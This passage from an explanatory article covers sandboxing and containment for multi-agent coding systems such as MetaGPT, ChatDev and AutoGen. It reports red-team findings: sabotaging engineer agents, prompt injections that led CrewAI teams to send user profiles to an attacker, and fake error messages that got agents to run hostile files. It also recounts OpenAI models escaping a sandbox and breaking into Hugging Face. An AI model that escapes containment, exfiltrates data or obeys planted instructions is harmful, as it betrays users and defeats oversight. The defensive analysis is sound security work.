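| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 91% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 98% | 44% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 84% | 60% | 81% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The attack did not lower the smallest model's results because the model was too weak to sabotage anything it would otherwise have got right. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model filled every role, and it was good at sabotaging code and equally good at repairing it. Neither the tester nor the fixer ran any code, so careful reading was enough for these short problems.

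McAllister and colleagues caution that bugs in a large project would be harder to find, and that they tested no model above 27 billion parameters. In their experiments, only the engineer was malicious. A compromised architect could be harder to correct, because the fixer would be comparing the code with a flawed design.

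## How execution can be contained

Containment limits what harmful code can do if reviewers and fixers fail to keep it out of a program. In the backup example, where a stranger's web page led to a program that sent the user's records away, most protections would act on the running process rather than on the documents or the code, so they would work no matter which agent the attacker misled.

### A separate place for the tests

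The basic protection is to run the tests in a container or a virtual machine, which separates them from the rest of the computer. A container, often created with Docker, is a group of processes to which the operating system gives its own files and network connection. If the tester runs the expense tracker's tests in one, *backup.py* can open the files in the container but not the photographs and publishing keys in the home directory.

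All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that opens files and assigns memory. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let hostile code escape its container. A virtual machine adds another barrier because it has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. It usually takes longer to start and needs more memory than a container.

A container can also limit system calls, the requests that processes make to the kernel. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, has a sandbox that permits only listed system calls. The sandbox also gives the code a separate file system and sends its network traffic through other containers, which can filter it.

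A single setting can undo much of this. In May 2024, the start command for OpenDevin, a coding agent, gave its container access to the host's Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker. Anyone who controls the socket can normally start a new container with access to any folder on the machine. OpenDevin probably needed the socket to create a separate sandbox for the agent's commands. Code in that sandbox might not have had access to the socket, but an attacker who took over the program managing the sandbox could have taken over the machine.

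### Files, keys and connections

With a throwaway file system, everything the process writes disappears after the run, so a test in the first round of repairs cannot leave an altered library behind for the second. The project itself must be kept, so the safest arrangement is to give the sandbox a copy and keep the original outside. If the container shares the real project folder, a test can rewrite *report.py* after the reviewer has approved it.

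Removing credentials from the process that runs the code keeps that process out of the user's accounts. A container alone does not do this, because it protects only what stays outside it. Triedman and colleagues note that a team of agents may need the user's passwords, emails and logged-in web pages to do its work, and that hostile code in the same container can reach them too. To show the danger, they had CrewAI teams read files and web pages containing instructions to compile a profile of the user and send it to the attacker. Depending on the models, this worked in 23% to 65% of attempts with local files and in 3% to 27% with web pages.

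The expense tracker's tests need no keys. Many programs keep keys in environment variables, which are named values that a new process normally inherits from the one that started it. The sandbox should therefore start the test process with almost no environment variables, rather than remove keys using a list that may be incomplete.

Cutting off the network prevents the process from sending the records to the stranger or downloading more hostile code. Some tests need a connection, so an operator may instead allow a short list of addresses, such as a server that supplies software packages. Containment then also depends on those services, because hostile code may be able to reach the outside through any that accept uploads or forward requests.

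In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards escaped a sandbox during internal security evaluations, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested the sandbox, but the models combined previously unknown flaws in a package service that the sandbox could reach. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet on its own.

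### Time, packages and approval

Limits on time and memory keep a runaway process from making the machine unusable. With a limit of 60 seconds per run and five rounds of repair, an endless loop wastes at most five minutes. These limits do little to prevent theft, because code can send a stolen key in less than a second.

Pinned dependencies are packages whose exact versions someone has fixed in advance, ideally with a digital fingerprint of each file. If the installer refuses everything else, an import line in the engineer's code can't cause an unlisted package to be installed. When the engineer invents a package name, the installation fails even if an attacker has published a package under that name. Pinning does not make a package safe, though, because if the chosen version is harmful, the system will install it every time.

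Human approval can stop a test before it starts, but how well this works depends partly on what the user sees. A user who is asked only "Run the tests?" learns nothing about *backup.py*, and a careful user would have to read the test and every file it loads.

Users are less likely to read approval requests carefully when the requests are frequent. Suppose a user reads one request in five, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. Harmful code in the first draft then has an 80% chance of running unread. If it steals a key on that run, spotting the code in the third round is too late. Approval is therefore better suited to rare decisions, such as adding a package or allowing a new network address, than to every run of a test-and-repair loop.

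Claude Code Runner, an independent tool, takes the opposite approach. It runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in Docker containers, where they can run any command "without asking for permission". It also puts each session's changes on a new branch, separate from the main project, so the user can inspect them before merging. Skipping the permission requests is reasonable if the container holds nothing valuable, but if it has a network connection and the user's keys, hostile code can still steal the keys.

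### Separating the test author from the runner

The agents need a key and a connection to reach their language model, unless it runs on the same machine. The tests usually need neither. If the whole company runs in one container, the tests get both anyway. A split design avoids this by separating the model that writes the tests from the program that runs them:

```
test author:  a language model with a key and a connection
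              writes test files
              has no tool that starts a process

controller:   an ordinary program
              copies the code and tests into a fresh sandbox
              starts the runner with a fixed command
              deletes the sandbox after the run

runner:       an ordinary program with no model, keys or network
              runs the tests and returns only the results
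```

A web page can still mislead the test author into writing a hostile test, but the test runs in a sandbox with no keys to steal and no outbound connection. The controller's command must be fixed in advance, or the 2024 flaw in MetaGPT's tester could recur outside the sandbox.

AgentCoder already has half of this design, because an ordinary script runs its tests, but that script also needs a sandbox.

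The runner should return results but no files, since changed files could carry hostile code back into the project. Pydantic's code runner, for example, returns a status, a list of the packages it installed, and the program's printed output and final value. If the run fails, an error message replaces the final value, and the status shows whether the installation or the program failed. This helps with the difficult decision in the repair loop, because a failed installation suggests that the engineer should leave the code alone.

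For the rounding error in the expense tracker, a short result could look like this:

```
status:   test failed
test:     test_march_total
message:  assert 1434 == 1435
```

The message is untrusted text because an attacker may have influenced the running code that produces it, and that code can print anything, including an instruction addressed to the engineer. In one attack by Triedman and colleagues, a file contained a fake error message saying that the agents had to run the file in order to read it. The coordinating agent acted on the message and ordered another agent to run the file.

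The status can also be false. Python tests often run in the same process as the code they check, so hostile code may be able to alter the test program and report a pass. A controller can treat a pass as evidence that the program works, but not that it is safe.

The controller could limit the length of the message, mark it as quoted data or return only the name of the failed test. Triedman and colleagues list marking as a defence others have proposed against prompt injection, but they did not test it against their attack. Returning less text makes repairs harder and rules out sending the engineer a run-time trace.

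The split also limits the harm a false message can cause. If no agent can start a process, a misled engineer can still write more bad code, but that code also runs in the sandbox. This protection disappears if another agent on the team has an unrestricted terminal.

### What the frameworks do by default

MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen all support Docker, but only AutoGen prefers it by default:

| System | Default | What the Docker option shares with the container |
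|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Runs on the user's machine | The file with the access key and the workspace |
| ChatDev 2.0 | Runs on the user's machine | The project's files; it also needs the keys |
| AutoGen | Runs code in Docker if possible, otherwise on the user's machine | A working folder, normally the current one |

MetaGPT's *Installation* page recommends an ordinary Python installation for most users, and the MetaGPT package page gives a command for the same kind of installation. Installed this way, MetaGPT runs the tester's processes under the user's account, without a container.

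MetaGPT's Docker command keeps most of the user's files out of the container, but it makes the file with the model provider's key available inside and leaves the network on. The test in the backup example could therefore still read the key and send it over the network. The command also starts the container in privileged mode, which removes many of the barriers between a container and its host. On a Linux machine, code with administrator rights in such a container can usually take over the host.

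According to MetaGPT, the container needs privileged mode to run a browser, which is used, among other things, to turn the architect's text into diagrams. MetaGPT can instead send the text to an online service that draws them. This requires no local browser, but it needs a connection and reveals part of the design to an outside company. A user who can do without diagrams and web browsing may be able to drop privileged mode, though the installation page doesn't describe such a set-up.

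ChatDev's developers have given two reasons for using Docker. In October 2023, about four months after the first code appeared, they added it to version 1.0 "for safe execution". For version 2.0, OpenBMB recommends running the program directly on the machine and offers Docker as an alternative that makes software packages easier to manage. The containers use a shared folder rather than a disposable copy, so changes to the local files also appear inside them, which is convenient for developers. OpenBMB's instructions tell users to put their keys in a file in the project folder, so users must take separate steps if they want to hide the keys from generated code.

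AutoGen's function for choosing where to run code uses Docker if it is available, according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors*. If Docker is unavailable, or the function fails to set up the Docker runner, it issues a warning and runs the code directly on the machine. A developer at a keyboard may notice the warning, but on an unattended server it may go unread in a log. A stricter function would refuse to run the code without Docker.

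When AutoGen does use Docker, it applies several of the protections described above. According to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors.docker*, which documents a pre-release of version 0.4, AutoGen sets a default time limit of 60 seconds and removes the container afterwards. The listed settings include no option to limit memory or switch off the network, and Docker normally leaves the network on and memory unlimited. The default working folder is the one AutoGen is started from, so starting it in the home directory may expose far more than the project.

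AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, also supports both methods, but its documentation recommends against running code directly on the host in production.

WorkBuddy, a newer coding agent, has a container set-up with tools for filtering network traffic and keeping lists of addresses. These tools block nothing until someone writes the rules. The set-up also installs *sudo*, a program that can give an ordinary user administrator rights for chosen commands, so the operator has to make sure that the agent cannot use it to change the rules. The set-up does not show what WorkBuddy restricts when run outside this container.

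### What isolation costs

Some correct programs fail in a strict sandbox. Suppose the expense tracker downloads exchange rates to convert foreign purchases. Without network access, the download fails, and the tester may report an error in the code. The engineer could then replace the working download with a fixed exchange rate, which would pass the test but make the program worse for the user.

The controller can prevent this mistake by reporting that the sandbox blocked a connection. The tester also needs a way to check the conversion. It can use a stand-in, a small piece of code that always returns the same exchange rates. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but the test will not detect a change in the real service's format. For a program that uses a database, the operator can put a temporary database with invented records in the sandbox. Allowing access to the real service would make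 the test more realistic but would create an opening in the sandbox's boundary.

Someone also has to prepare the sandbox by installing the right version of Python and every package the program needs, and an existing project may not list them all. Automatic tools can scan the import lines or use a model to write the set-up from the project's instructions. Both methods can choose the wrong package, so a person should check the list before pinning it. The operator can then install the packages once, save the prepared environment and use a fresh copy for each run with the network off.

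This effort makes sense for a company that processes strangers' requests all day. Someone who wants a single expense tracker may find it easier to leave the tests off and read the code, or to run the program on a spare computer or virtual machine with no personal files.

### When the program leaves the sandbox

Isolation protects the machine that runs the tests, but the finished program can still do harm when the user runs it elsewhere. Even a perfect test sandbox would not stop the attack that Bowers and colleagues studied, which targets the delivered program.

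In the backup example, *backup.py* tries to upload the records during the test but fails because the sandbox has no network. The tester reports the error, and the engineer adds a line that ignores failed uploads. The program then passes every test, but when the user installs it on a laptop with an internet connection, it uploads the records on the first attempt.

A sandbox can provide a warning if it records blocked connections and someone compares them with the original request. For example, if an expense tracker is supposed to keep its records on the user's computer, a connection to an unknown address is suspicious. The code still needs review, because this check can miss an upload that starts only on a certain date or only outside the sandbox.

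The user can also restrict the finished program. An expense tracker that needs only its own records can run in a container without network access, where *backup.py* would keep failing. A program that emails a monthly report needs a network connection and permission to send email. The user could limit it to one mail server, but hostile code could still email the records to a stranger through that server.
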